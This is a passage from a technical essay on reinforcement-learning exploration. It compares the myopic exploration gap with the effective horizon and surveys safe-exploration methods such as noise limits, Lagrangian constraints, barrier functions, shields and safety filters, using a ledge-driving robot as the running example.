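α = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of (J(π′) − J(π)) / √c,

where J is the expected return. The number c must be large enough that neither π nor π′ visits any state and action, at any step of the episode, more than c times as often as the noisy version of π does. A better policy π′ therefore counts for a lot if it brings a large improvement and the noise often leads the agent where π′ would go.

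If π′ differs from π in B actions, ε-greedy noise makes all B changes with probability (ε/A)^B, so c is around (A/ε)^B and the gap is multiplied by (ε/A)^(B/2). Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the agent follows a poor policy is at most proportional to 1/α², times terms for the episode's length and the problem's complexity. They also construct problems where ε-greedy exploration can't avoid the factor 1/α².

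They illustrate this with a grid in which an agent has to walk 13 steps to a goal. In one version only the goal carries a reward. In another, someone has left breadcrumbs along the shortest path, each worth a small reward. Suppose there are four actions, ε is 0.1, and a breadcrumb lies at every second step. The gap formulas then give:

| Rewards | Bound on the gap α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | ½ (ε/A)^(13/2) | about 3 × 10²¹ |
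| Breadcrumbs on the way to the goal | at least (1/26)(ε/A) | at most about 1 million |

In a third version, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. An ε-greedy agent learns to follow them, and once it has collected them all, its gap is as small as it would be without breadcrumbs. Frequent rewards help a dithering agent only if they lead towards the goal.

The dynamics can also make dithering effective. If actions barely affect which state comes next, all policies visit much the same states, so the agent sees what it needs to whatever it does. If actions have no effect at all on later states, the gap is at least √(ε/A) times the return that π is missing, with no exponential term. Dann and colleagues also point to earlier proofs that simple random noise explores optimally in linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. Their own guarantees are for algorithms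 that learn value functions, so for policy gradient methods the gap is only a guide.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues compiled BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments without randomness, taken from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid mazes. They cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that a computer could list every state, which let them calculate exactly how hard each environment should be according to different theories. Then they trained PPO and DQN on all of them for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the environments and DQN in 117.

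In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if it then acted completely at random until the episode ended. PPO solved 77 per cent of these environments and 29 per cent of the others.

This led them to a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At the first step of the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions to the end, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return, and moves on to the second step. Over an episode of T steps, this takes

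T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. The *effective horizon*, H, is the smallest value of k + log_A m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. (This H is not the episode length in the bound for RLSVI.) Trying everything would take a number of steps proportional to A^T, so dithering has a chance when H is much smaller than T.

If one exact sequence of actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing, H is about as long as the episode. If every step along the best route earns 1, H is close to 1. H stays the same if the agent receives those rewards in a lump at the end, because the average final reward still shows which first action was better. A reward can therefore come late and still be easy to learn from. Learning becomes hard when an agent that takes one right step and then acts randomly does no better on average than one that takes a wrong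 step and then acts randomly.

The deep-sea grid is close to the worst case. With N = 50 and treasure in the chest, GORP has to search all action sequences to a depth of at least 44 before random continuations find the treasure often enough to outweigh the penalty for going right. By contrast, the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway* have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for that game is about 10^25 steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

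Across BRIDGE, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The best earlier theory in the comparison reached 0.69 and 0.58. A bound for optimistic exploration reached only 0.26 and 0.31, which makes sense because neither algorithm explores that way. The effective-horizon bound was still typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, so it is better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at predicting how long training will take.

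The analysis requires a finite set of actions and ignores generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to environments with randomness. Its algorithm, SQIRL, collects data by acting randomly, fits a function to the random policy's values, then improves the fit with a few steps of lookahead. SQIRL failed in some environments where PPO or DQN succeeded, but overall its results were about as similar to theirs as PPO's were to DQN's.

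### Where the two measures disagree

Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which the myopic exploration gap is not useful. Always going left earns the maximum reward, T, and always going right earns T − 1. The effective horizon is 1, so the problem is easy. But if a learning agent has settled on always going right, the only better policy differs from its own at every step. Then c is A^T, and Dann and colleagues' bound is no better than the bound for trying every sequence of actions. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this happens whenever there are distracting rewards, however distant.

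The example shows that the gap can be far too pessimistic, but it weakens the case for the gap less than it seems to, because the agent that goes right loses only one point out of T and Dann and colleagues' theorem lets designers ignore nearly optimal policies. The misleading breadcrumbs also show that such traps can do serious harm. In the counterexample, GORP avoids the trap because it evaluates each action by what follows under random behaviour, whereas PPO and DQN add noise to what they have learned so far and can get stuck. Misleading breadcrumbs would trap GORP too, unless it tried very long sequences of actions, because random continuations reach a nearby breadcrumb far more often than a distant goal. Laidlaw and colleagues left the gap out of their comparison on BRIDGE, partly because it is hard to calculate, so nobody has compared the two measures there.

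The myopic exploration gap and the effective horizon also respond differently to *reward shaping*, in which designers add small rewards for progress that cancel out over an episode and so leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping changes the effective horizon, but it does not change the myopic exploration gap if the agent stores its values in a table. Dann and colleagues infer from the unchanged gap that shaping does not make ε-greedy exploration more efficient, and they attribute shaping's successes to the agent's initial values.

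On 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid mazes, the change in the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in PPO's training time and 0.35 with the change in DQN's. However, it predicted the size of the change poorly. For PPO, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 1.3. The evidence is also incomplete, because Laidlaw and colleagues counted only mazes that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, which excludes any it solved only with shaping.

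### When dithering is enough

Both measures support a practical rule: dithering is enough if, at each stage of learning, a few random changes to the agent's behavior often produce a visible improvement, and a series of such improvements leads to a good policy. The number of steps before the reward arrives matters less than the number of choices that must all be right before the return changes at all.

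The original ledge task probably meets this condition. The robot receives reward for every centimetre it gains, so a slight turn away from the rubble increases its reward within a few steps, as does the next slight turn. If a wide band of rubble separated the robot from the smooth stone, each of the first twenty steps towards the stone would lower the reward. With dithering, the robot would then learn to stay where it was, just as the agent learned to leave the cart motionless.

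Designers can often change a task so that it meets the condition. They can add intermediate rewards that lead in the right direction, start some episodes close to the goal, or begin with a competent policy so that the noise explores around its behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 82 environments with such a pre-trained policy in place of random actions, and report that the effective horizon predicted how much starting from that policy would help PPO. The rule also fits the 2026 finding in *Value-Guided Flow* that Gaussian noise becomes less informative beyond about ten action components, since more components have to be right at the same time.

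GORP also provides a rough check before training. Designers can run many episodes that begin with different actions and continue at random, then compare the average returns. If the first action makes no measurable difference, an agent that starts from random behaviour and dithers will have nothing to learn from. The check takes only computing time in a simulator, but driving at random on a real ledge could send the robot over the edge.

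## How noise causes harm and how its size can be limited

Driving at random is an extreme case, but adding modest noise to a competent policy can also cause harm. The robot draws a new perturbation ten times a second, and a single bad draw may be enough.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the ledge robot's mean steering angle is 3 degrees towards the drop, σ is 2 degrees, and any angle beyond 7 degrees is dangerous. The limit lies two standard deviations from the mean action, so one step crosses it with a probability of 2.3 per cent. Over 100 independent steps, or ten seconds of driving, the probability of at least one crossing is

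1 − (1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 0.90.

To keep the risk over those 100 steps to 1 per cent, the designers can allow a risk of about 0.01 per cent at each step. That requires a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations, so σ has to fall from 2 degrees to about 1.1. The part of the gradient's variance that is proportional to 1/σ² then rises about 3.5-fold. Where that part dominates, the robot needs about 3.5 times as many drives for an equally reliable update.

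*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies the same rule to a series of experiments. If the total probability of failure over N trajectories may be at most δ, each trajectory is allowed δ/N, and the trajectories need not be independent. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) allows any shares, equal or not, that add up to at most δ.

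Longer training requires only a small increase in the margin. For 500 drives of 100 steps each, a total risk of 1 per cent leaves 0.00002 per cent per step, which requires a margin of about 5.1 standard deviations instead of 3.7. The increase is small because a normal distribution has thin tails. A program can guarantee that its own noise is normal, but gusts of wind and slipping wheels may produce large deviations far more often than a normal distribution would.

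Persistent noise concentrates the crossings in a few drives. If the robot draws one perturbation and holds it for the whole drive, it crosses the limit in only 2.3 per cent of drives, but in those drives it crosses at all 100 steps. The average number of crossings is the same, but a hundred steps in a row towards the drop are much more likely to end in a fall than two or three scattered ones.

If the limit concerned only the steering angle, the designers could cap the command with a simple filter. But the danger usually depends on the state as well, so an angle that is harmless beside the wall may be fatal near the edge.

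### Small noise around a safe baseline

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, call σ the "risk parameter". Their algorithm, PI-SRL, learns in two stages and uses a safe but mediocre baseline controller as the teacher.

In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline by building a memory of states, each stored with an action. In every new state, it finds the nearest stored state. If the distance is at most a threshold θ, it repeats the action stored there. Otherwise, it takes the baseline's action and stores it with the new state. Because the copy is in control for most of this stage, the baseline supplies actions for the states that the copy's small errors lead to. When the agent simply recorded the baseline on a simulated helicopter, the copy still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored states. The selective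 method worked with at most 49,735 stored states.

In the second stage the agent adds its noise to the stored actions, and the baseline takes over only on unfamiliar ground. The agent learns only from episodes whose return comes within 5 per cent of the best so far. In those, a perturbed action replaces the stored one if

r + γV(s′) − V(s) > 0,

where V is the estimated return from a state. In other words, the step must have turned out better than the estimate for s predicted. Unfamiliar states from good episodes join the memory.

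García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a company. In the parking task, where steering commands range from −1 to 1, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but barely improved on the baseline. With σ = 0.09, the agent found a shorter route and earned 3,053 points over 500 trials, compared with about 2,375 at the baseline's average. It also collided 78.8 times on average. At σ = 0.9, it collided more and earned less. The σ of 0.1 usually used with DDPG is close to the 0.09 tested here.

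The simulated steering also had random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When García and Fernández raised this to 0.3, the car collided repeatedly even with σ = 0. Designers therefore control only part of the total noise, and a setting that was safe under small disturbances may not be safe under larger ones.

On the helicopter and company tasks, the noise level σ that produced the highest reward was ten times the largest one that caused no failures. The helicopter agent scored slightly below the evolutionary method that won the 2009 competition, but it crashed far less often. In the pole-balancing task, failures became rarer as the agent learned to keep the pole upright. At the noise level with the highest reward, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000.

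There is no proof that PI-SRL's second stage meets any of the stricter standards. García and Fernández concede that the algorithm is completely safe only if it stops after the copying stage, when it performs no better than the baseline. The method also needs a lot of prior knowledge. The baseline must be safe in the states it demonstrates and able to return to familiar states from unfamiliar ones, and nearby states must require similar actions.

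The threshold can fail on the ledge because it limits distance from past experience, not from the edge. Suppose, ignoring heading and speed, that the baseline never comes within 30 centimetres of the edge and θ is 5 centimetres. At 26 centimetres the robot's state counts as familiar, so it keeps adding noise. At 24 the baseline takes over, but if the drive goes well, that state joins the memory and everything down to 19 centimetres becomes familiar. After a few good drives, the robot could be adding noise all the way to the drop.

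### Noise that fits the remaining margin

Designers who have a rough model of the robot can set the noise by how much room is left. Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, use a linear model,

next state ≈ A × state + B × action + disturbance,

and choose each action by one of three rules:

1. If the state is within its limits and the next one will probably be too, the agent takes the mean action plus Gaussian noise, with the noise scaled to the margin.
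2. If the state is within its limits but the margin is too small for the disturbance alone, the agent takes a cautious action without noise.
3. If the state is outside its limits, the agent takes a prepared sequence of actions that brings it back within a few steps with high probability.

For a single limited quantity, such as speed, the noise under the first rule must satisfy

√(b²σ² + σ_w²) ≤ (m − x̂ − e) / z.

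Here m is the limit, x̂ is the value the model predicts after the mean action, and e is the largest error the model can make. The disturbance has standard deviation σ_w, b is the effect of one unit of action, and z is the number of standard deviations needed for the required probability.

Suppose the ledge robot must stay below 2 metres per second. The model predicts 1.4 and can be wrong by up to 0.1, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1. With z = 2.5, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the speed change caused by the noise can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.2² − 0.1²), or about 0.17 metres per second. If the predicted speed rises to 1.65, the right-hand side falls to 0.1, which leaves no room for noise. Above 1.65, the robot takes the cautious action.

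The agent doesn't need a safe policy to start, but the designers must know A and B. They must also know a bound on the model's error for every state and action, and the mean and variance of the disturbance, which must be normally distributed. The action must also affect each limited quantity within one step. Motor commands affect speed that quickly, but if steering changes the robot's heading first and its distance from the edge a step later, the rule as it stands does not cover that distance.

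Okawa and colleagues prove that the limits hold with at least a chosen probability η at every time step. They combined the rule with DDPG and tested it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated robot arm. For the pendulum, η was 0.95, episodes lasted 100 steps, and the speed had to stay within 6 radians per second. Their linear model left out gravity, which can change the pendulum's speed by up to 0.74 radians per second in one step, but the error bound accounted for this. Over ten runs of 100 episodes, the agents improved on both tasks, and the limits held with a frequency of at least η at every time step. An earlier version that ignored disturbances did not meet this requirement.

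A guarantee for each step still allows unsafe steps to add up over an episode. With η = 0.95, an episode of 100 steps may contain five unsafe steps on average, and almost every episode could contain at least one. The method therefore meets the second of the four standards, an average cost within budget in every training episode, if the budget is five unsafe steps. Designers who want at most a 1 per cent chance of any violation in an episode can set η to 0.9999. But the proof then requires the recovery sequence in the third rule to work with a probability above 0.999999, and limiting the risk over the whole of training would require an even higher probability.

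### Updates that do not make the policy worse

Noise can also do harm through learning. If an unlucky batch of drives gives a misleading gradient, the update may turn a decent policy into a dangerous one. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini and colleagues assume that the reward already reflects every danger. They require each new policy to have at least the expected return of the one before, so if the first policy is safe by this measure, all later ones are too.

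Their guarantee depends on how sharply the expected return J can curve as the policy's parameters change. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature and ‖g‖ the length of the gradient. A step of size α along the exact gradient then gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α‖g‖² − ½α²L‖g‖².

The first term would be the gain if the slope stayed constant, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. The guaranteed gain is positive for any step size below 2/L and largest at 1/L.

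In practice the robot has only an estimate, ĝ, from N drives. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most c/√N for some constant c. If the designers allow for that error and maximise the guaranteed gain per drive, they get

α = 1/(2L) and N = 4c²/‖ĝ‖².

The batch has to grow as the gradient shrinks, so the last improvements need the most data. In the one-step steering example, with σ = 0.5, an estimated gradient of 2 and δ = 0.05, the simplest bound on the error gives about 440 trials for one update. If the same δ had to cover 1,000 updates, this bound would require 1,000 times as many trials for each, although sharper bounds would require fewer.

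For a Gaussian policy whose mean action is linear in features of the state, the bound is

L = (2φ²R / (σ²(1 − γ)²)) × (1 + 2γ / (π(1 − γ))),

where R is the largest possible reward per step and φ bounds the size of the features. The safe step size is therefore proportional to σ². With φ = R = 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the step size 1/L is about 0.000000008.

This conflicts with the first calculation in this section, which supports using less noise. Cutting σ from 2 degrees to 1.1 divides the largest safe step by about 3.5, and each update may also need about 3.5 times as many drives. The robot could therefore need around 12 times as much driving to move the policy equally far with the same guarantee.

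The bound is often far too cautious. In the steering example, the curvature is 2 at every noise scale, so smaller noise would not require smaller steps. The general formula has to cover rewards with sudden drops, which only the noise smooths out. The ledge has such a drop, so some of this caution is justified there.

Safe policy gradients require no model of the robot's surroundings, but the designers must know the constants in the formula and start from an acceptable policy. The guarantee holds only with high probability. It resembles the second standard but applies to the return instead of a separate cost, so an update that made the robot much faster and slightly more likely to fall could count as an improvement. The guarantee also doesn't protect individual drives. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of crossing the steering limit may keep that chance after every update.

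### Choosing σ during training

Since less noise means smaller safe steps, an algorithm that adapts σ should weigh the immediate loss from noise against faster learning later. Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020), in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, do this by choosing σ to increase

J + ασ²‖∇J‖,

where ∇J is the gradient for the mean action's parameters. The expression approximates the return after the next update, whose length is ασ². In the steering example it equals

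−(μ − 1)² + σ²(2α|μ − 1| − 1).

With α = 1, the noise grows while the mean action is more than 0.5 away from the best action, and shrinks after that. An ordinary policy gradient would shrink the noise from the start.

On a simulated cart-pole task, this method, called MEPG, reached the best possible performance whether σ started at 5 or at 0.5, although its returns oscillated. With σ fixed at 5, the noise kept performance below the optimum, and with σ fixed at 0.5, the agent explored too little. Ordinary gradient ascent on σ always reduced it.

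MEPG has no safety guarantee. A second version, SEPG, limits how much the expected return can fall at each update. It alternates between updating the mean action and updating σ, because the proof does not cover changing both at once. On a simple one-dimensional control task, SEPG improved steadily while lowering σ. When the only requirement was never to do worse than the initial policy, it learned faster and reached the optimum in a reasonable time.

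The cart-pole results were less encouraging. The researchers allowed the return to fall by 10, 100 or 1,000 points per update and, for simplicity, ignored errors in the gradient estimate. Even so, SEPG reached the best performance in a reasonable time only when the allowed drop was very large. A drop of 1,000 points is as much as the best policy can earn, so that limit offers practically no protection. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful limits slow learning severely.

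### Why safer noise is still undirected

None of these methods uses the noise to find out what the agent doesn't know. PI-SRL comes closest, since it checks whether a state is familiar, but it stops exploring when the state is unfamiliar. Okawa and colleagues' rule permits the most noise where the margin is widest, even if the robot has driven there many times. MEPG responds to the size of the gradient, which can be close to zero when a large reward lies many steps away. A footnote in the 2019 work on safe policy gradients restricts its scope to undirected exploration and excludes the question of how to explore. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), by contrast, a planner chooses the trajectories on which its model is most uncertain, among those that satisfy the safety constraints.

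Reducing the noise also makes distant rewards harder to find. If a faster route requires the robot to steer at least 2 degrees to the right of its mean action for twenty steps in a row, cutting σ from 2 degrees to 1.1 lowers the chance of finding it from about one in 10^16 per attempt to about one in 10^30.

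## Constraints and safety filters around a noisy policy

Designers can protect the robot without reducing its noise. They can add a cost constraint to the objective, so that the policy learns to stay within a budget, or place a filter between the policy and the motors to correct dangerous commands. In either case, the robot usually keeps exploring with the noise its underlying algorithm adds.

### Putting a price on cost

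In a CMDP, the robot maximises J_r while keeping J_c within the budget d. Lagrangian methods remove the constraint and charge a price λ, called the *multiplier*, for each unit of cost over budget:

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_r. The policy that maximises L against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget. The algorithm approximates the contest with small steps, uphill for θ and downhill for λ:

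θ ← θ + α (∇J_r − λ ∇J_c)

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_c − d)).

The first line is an ordinary policy gradient with r − λc as the reward, so REINFORCE can estimate it from the same noisy actions as before. The second line raises λ when recent drives have exceeded the limit on c and lowers it when they have stayed under.

Suppose a single parameter x sets how close the ledge robot drives to the edge, scaled so that an average drive includes x steps in the ten-centimetre strip. The return is 5x − 0.25x² and the budget is 2. At x = 2, one more step in the strip would add return at a rate of 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the right price is 4. Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, with α = 0.4, β = 0.25 and exact gradients, training goes as follows:

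| Update | Steps in the strip, x | Price, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

The robot exceeds its limit on steps in the strip after every update from the second to the tenth, and at worst it spends about three times the permitted number there. Once the penalty starts to rise, it equals β times the sum of the overruns, so it can't reach 4 until the overruns add up to 4/0.25 = 16 steps. A larger β makes the penalty reach 4 sooner but also makes it swing more, and at β = 0.5 the swings in this example never die away.

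A guarantee about the average can hold despite these swings. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, point out that several policy gradient methods for CMDPs bound only the average violation over all the policies tried in training. Training could satisfy such a bound even if one policy spent six steps in the strip and later ones spent none there.

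In control terms, the multiplier is an *integral controller*, which reacts to the sum of past errors. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, describe a successful variant, PID-Lagrangian, that also responds to the current overrun and to how fast it is changing, so the multiplier can rise sooner. Their own method, Simmer, starts with a stricter budget than the real one and relaxes it while costs stay low. They had noticed that stricter budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost.

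### Keeping every policy within budget

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) has no price that builds up over time. At each update, it estimates how a change Δ in the parameters would affect both return and cost, then solves

maximise ∇J_r · Δ subject to J_c + ∇J_c · Δ ≤ d,

with a further limit on how much the policy may change. At x = 1.5, the ledge robot could move by at most 0.5, however much return a larger step promised. But CPO's safety guarantee relies on exact information, as Ni and Kamgarpour note, and the robot has only estimates. If it estimates its cost at 1.5 and the true value is 1.9, the same step takes it to 2.4.

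A *log barrier* makes the price rise before the policy reaches the limit. The algorithm maximises

B(θ) = J_r(θ) + η log(d − J_c(θ)),

whose gradient is

∇J_r − (η / (d − J_c)) ∇J_c.

This is the Lagrangian update with a cost multiplier that depends on the remaining margin instead of past overruns. With η = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.2 when the ledge robot never enters the strip, 0.8 when it averages 1.5 steps there, and 4 when it averages 1.9. The robot settles at about 1.9 steps, and its return is about 0.4 below the possible 9. A smaller η would reduce this loss but let the robot get closer to the limit.

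A large step could still jump over the barrier. Ni and Kamgarpour analyse an algorithm, LB-SGD, that cautiously estimates the remaining margin and shortens its steps to fit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy from first to last has an expected cost within budget. The last policy is also close to optimal, apart from an error that depends on how flexible the policy network is. The safety guarantee meets the second of the four standards of safety, but it covers only expected cost, so a single drive can still go over budget.

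The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and a lot of data. Each time the remaining margin halves, the bound on the number of drives needed for an accurate gradient grows 16-fold. Halving the permitted error in the final return multiplies the bound on total data by about 64. The factor is about 16 for the best comparable method, which guarantees only that violations average out to zero.

The proof also depends on dithering, because it assumes that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring. Gaussian policies meet this assumption, but softmax policies stop meeting it as they become deterministic, so designers have to keep the parameters within a range where the policy stays random enough.

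### Filters that correct each command

A budget for expected cost can't stop a single bad draw of the noise, but a filter can. The most common kind for continuous actions projects the proposed action a onto the set of safe actions:

a′ = the safe action with the smallest ‖a′ − a‖².

The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses a linear model, trained beforehand, to predict a safety signal c one step ahead: c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a. If c may not exceed C, the nearest safe action is

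a′ = a − g · max(0, c + g · a − C) / ‖g‖².

Suppose the ledge robot is 1.5 centimetres outside the strip, and each degree of steering towards the drop brings it 0.5 centimetres closer in the next step. The policy proposes 7 degrees, which would put the robot 2 centimetres inside the strip. The formula subtracts 0.5 × 2 / 0.25 = 4 degrees, so the robot steers 3 degrees towards the drop.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that this layer looks only one step ahead. If the robot is heading for the drop at full speed, it may already be too late for any available command to stop it. Other filters take later steps into account.

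A *shield* calculates the probability that each action will lead to a violation within a set number of steps, and blocks those that are too risky. It checks actions one at a time, so it suits agents with few actions and can't cover a continuous range such as steering angles.

A *control barrier function*, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter permits only actions for which

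dh/dt ≥ −κh.

If h is the distance from the strip and κ is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 60 centimetres per second when it is 30 centimetres away, but at no more than 10 when it is 5 away. Under this rule h can shrink but never reach zero. The designers need a model of the robot, or data to learn one from, and the rule may require a sharper turn than the wheels can make.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a filter that plans ahead with a model. It accepts an action only if some sequence of later actions leads to a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe, whatever errors the model makes within a stated bound. Because the filter plans at every step, it takes more computation than the other methods.

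### Safety critics and recovery policies

Designers without a good model can learn the filter. A *safety critic* estimates how dangerous the situation is, and a *recovery policy* takes over when the estimate gets too high. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) first trains both in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. Its safety critic estimates how many steps the recovery policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of cases. A second critic estimates how close the agent will come to failure on the way.

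They then froze the critics and the recovery policy while a new agent learned to reach chosen positions. In a task where a cart must keep a pole upright, the recovery policy took over when the estimate exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when the agent's own action brought the estimate below 30. The worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and some runs had none. A simulated drone made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps.

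Every mistake with the cart happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that they had been trained on little data from such situations. The number of mistakes also varied widely between recovery policies trained in the same way. This method can make accidents rare, but it can't rule them out.

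### Violations during training

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from 2019, became a standard test for constrained methods. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Its baselines were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and the related algorithm TRPO. All of these methods learn about the hazards by entering them. Sootla and colleagues considered it nearly impossible for an agent without a model to avoid violations completely, so they aimed to reduce them.

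Later benchmarks show that ordinary agents don't necessarily stop breaking safety rules as they learn. Krasowski and colleagues found that agents without a filter still broke them after learning had converged. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for SAC on a simulated drone and on one version of a robot-arm air hockey task. In both tasks, SAC performed better by breaking the limits, so more training would not have helped. Agents with a filter kept violations close to zero throughout.

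*Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (Chen and Liu, 2023) compares several methods on a harder problem, in which a vehicle has to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles and earns a reward only at the far side. Chen and Liu's own filter uses the *safe set algorithm*, a relative of control barrier functions that intervenes only when an obstacle is close or approaching fast. They trained each agent for 50 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

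| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 without protection | 2.0% | 31.7% |
| CPO | 7.4% | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic shield | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Control barrier function | 74.6% | 3.6% |
| Safe set algorithm | 50.2% | 0.8% |

CPO did badly in a test that was hardly fair to it. Chen and Liu chose 50 episodes because that was enough for agents with their own filter. CPO starts with no knowledge of the obstacles and needs many trials to learn about them. TD3 collided less than CPO mainly because it learned to stay at the starting line, where no obstacle could reach it. The filters used a correct model of the vehicle from the first step. Even so, the safe set algorithm didn't prevent every collision, because obstacles sometimes closed in from several directions and left no safe action.

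### What a filter keeps the agent from learning

Filters can speed up learning, since the agent wastes no time on crashes. In the hardest air hockey task Magliano and colleagues tried, SAC learned nothing without a safety layer. But a filter also limits which data the agent can collect. Suppose the ledge robot's filter keeps the robot 40 centimetres from the edge because the stone there is assumed to be slippery. If the stone is dry, the robot will never gather the data that would show this, and will never learn the fastest line.

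In the cart experiments, agents with a recovery policy reached about 70 per cent of the target positions, while agents without protection reached about 98 per cent. Some targets lay so close to the end of the track that the recovery policy kept the cart from reaching them. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues lowered the upper threshold from 70 steps to 30, the agents made no mistakes but reached very few targets.

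Projection can also miss the best action among those it allows. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that the nearest safe action need not be the best safe one. For example, suppose an action has two components, x and y, with the value

Q = −(x − 2)² − 9(y − 2)²,

and an action is safe only if x + y ≤ 2. The agent prefers (2, 2), which the filter projects to (1, 1), with a value of −10. The safe action (0.2, 1.8) has a value of −3.6. Projection treats a change in x and an equal change in y as equally harmless, although the change in y costs nine times as much. For agents that learn a value function, Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the highest value among the safe actions directly.

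### Restricting only movement towards the limit

Some safety layers restrict exploration more than safety requires. ATACOM, which Magliano and colleagues set out to improve, allows free movement parallel to a limit but scales down movement both towards and away from it as the robot gets close. A robot near the edge of the ledge can hardly steer towards the drop or back towards the wall, so it tends to stay near the edge.

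*Directional constraints* remove the second restriction. The layer first cancels any drift that would by itself carry the robot towards the limit. It then calculates whether the proposed action would increase the constrained quantity. If so, it scales the action as before, and otherwise it ignores that constraint. With several limits, it does this for each one.

In simulations of a drone and air hockey robots, with 15 runs per setting, agents with directional constraints learned faster than those with the original layer and generally performed better by the end. Violations were generally lower or about the same, except in the first stage of training, when the robots moved more freely. The safety guarantee is the same as for the original layer, but it assumes a perfect model. The air hockey arm's model left out its motor control, and faster movements caused small violations. When the agent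 had to learn the constraints from data, directional constraints helped in one version of the air hockey task and made no clear difference in another.

Directional constraints let more of SAC's noise reach the robot, but don't direct it.

### Other ways of exploring behind a filter

Chen and Liu also tested whether better exploration would help a filtered agent. With the safe set algorithm alone, TD3 failed to reach the goal in 49 per cent of episodes even though it rarely collided. Obstacles kept forcing the vehicle back, and it often ended up staying near the start. They tried parameter noise and random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for novelty. It trains one network to predict the output of a second, randomly initialised network, and adds the prediction error to the agent's reward. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar states.

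| Exploration | Goal / collision, no filter | Goal / collision, with filter | Episodes to target score, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 2.0% / 31.7% | 50.2% / 0.8% | 254 |
| Parameter noise | 3.6% / 19.6% | 40.4% / 1.3% | 251 |
| Novelty bonus | 5.2% / 47.8% | 71.4% / 1.4% | 23 |

The novelty bonus caused more collisions when there was no filter, because the agent sought out unfamiliar situations among the obstacles. With the filter, the bonus raised the success rate by 21 percentage points and the collision rate by less than one point. Parameter noise lowered the filtered agent's success rate, possibly because a random change to the policy was still unlikely to produce a complete route through the traffic.

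The fall from 254 episodes to 23 probably overstates how much faster a typical run became. Chen and Liu recorded 1,000 episodes for any run that never reached the target score, so two such runs out of ten would account for 200 of the 254. The bonus may have helped mainly by keeping agents from getting stuck. The results also all come from one simulated task. Still, they are direct evidence that a filter can keep an agent safe while a separate component directs its exploration.

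### Credit for an action the agent did not take

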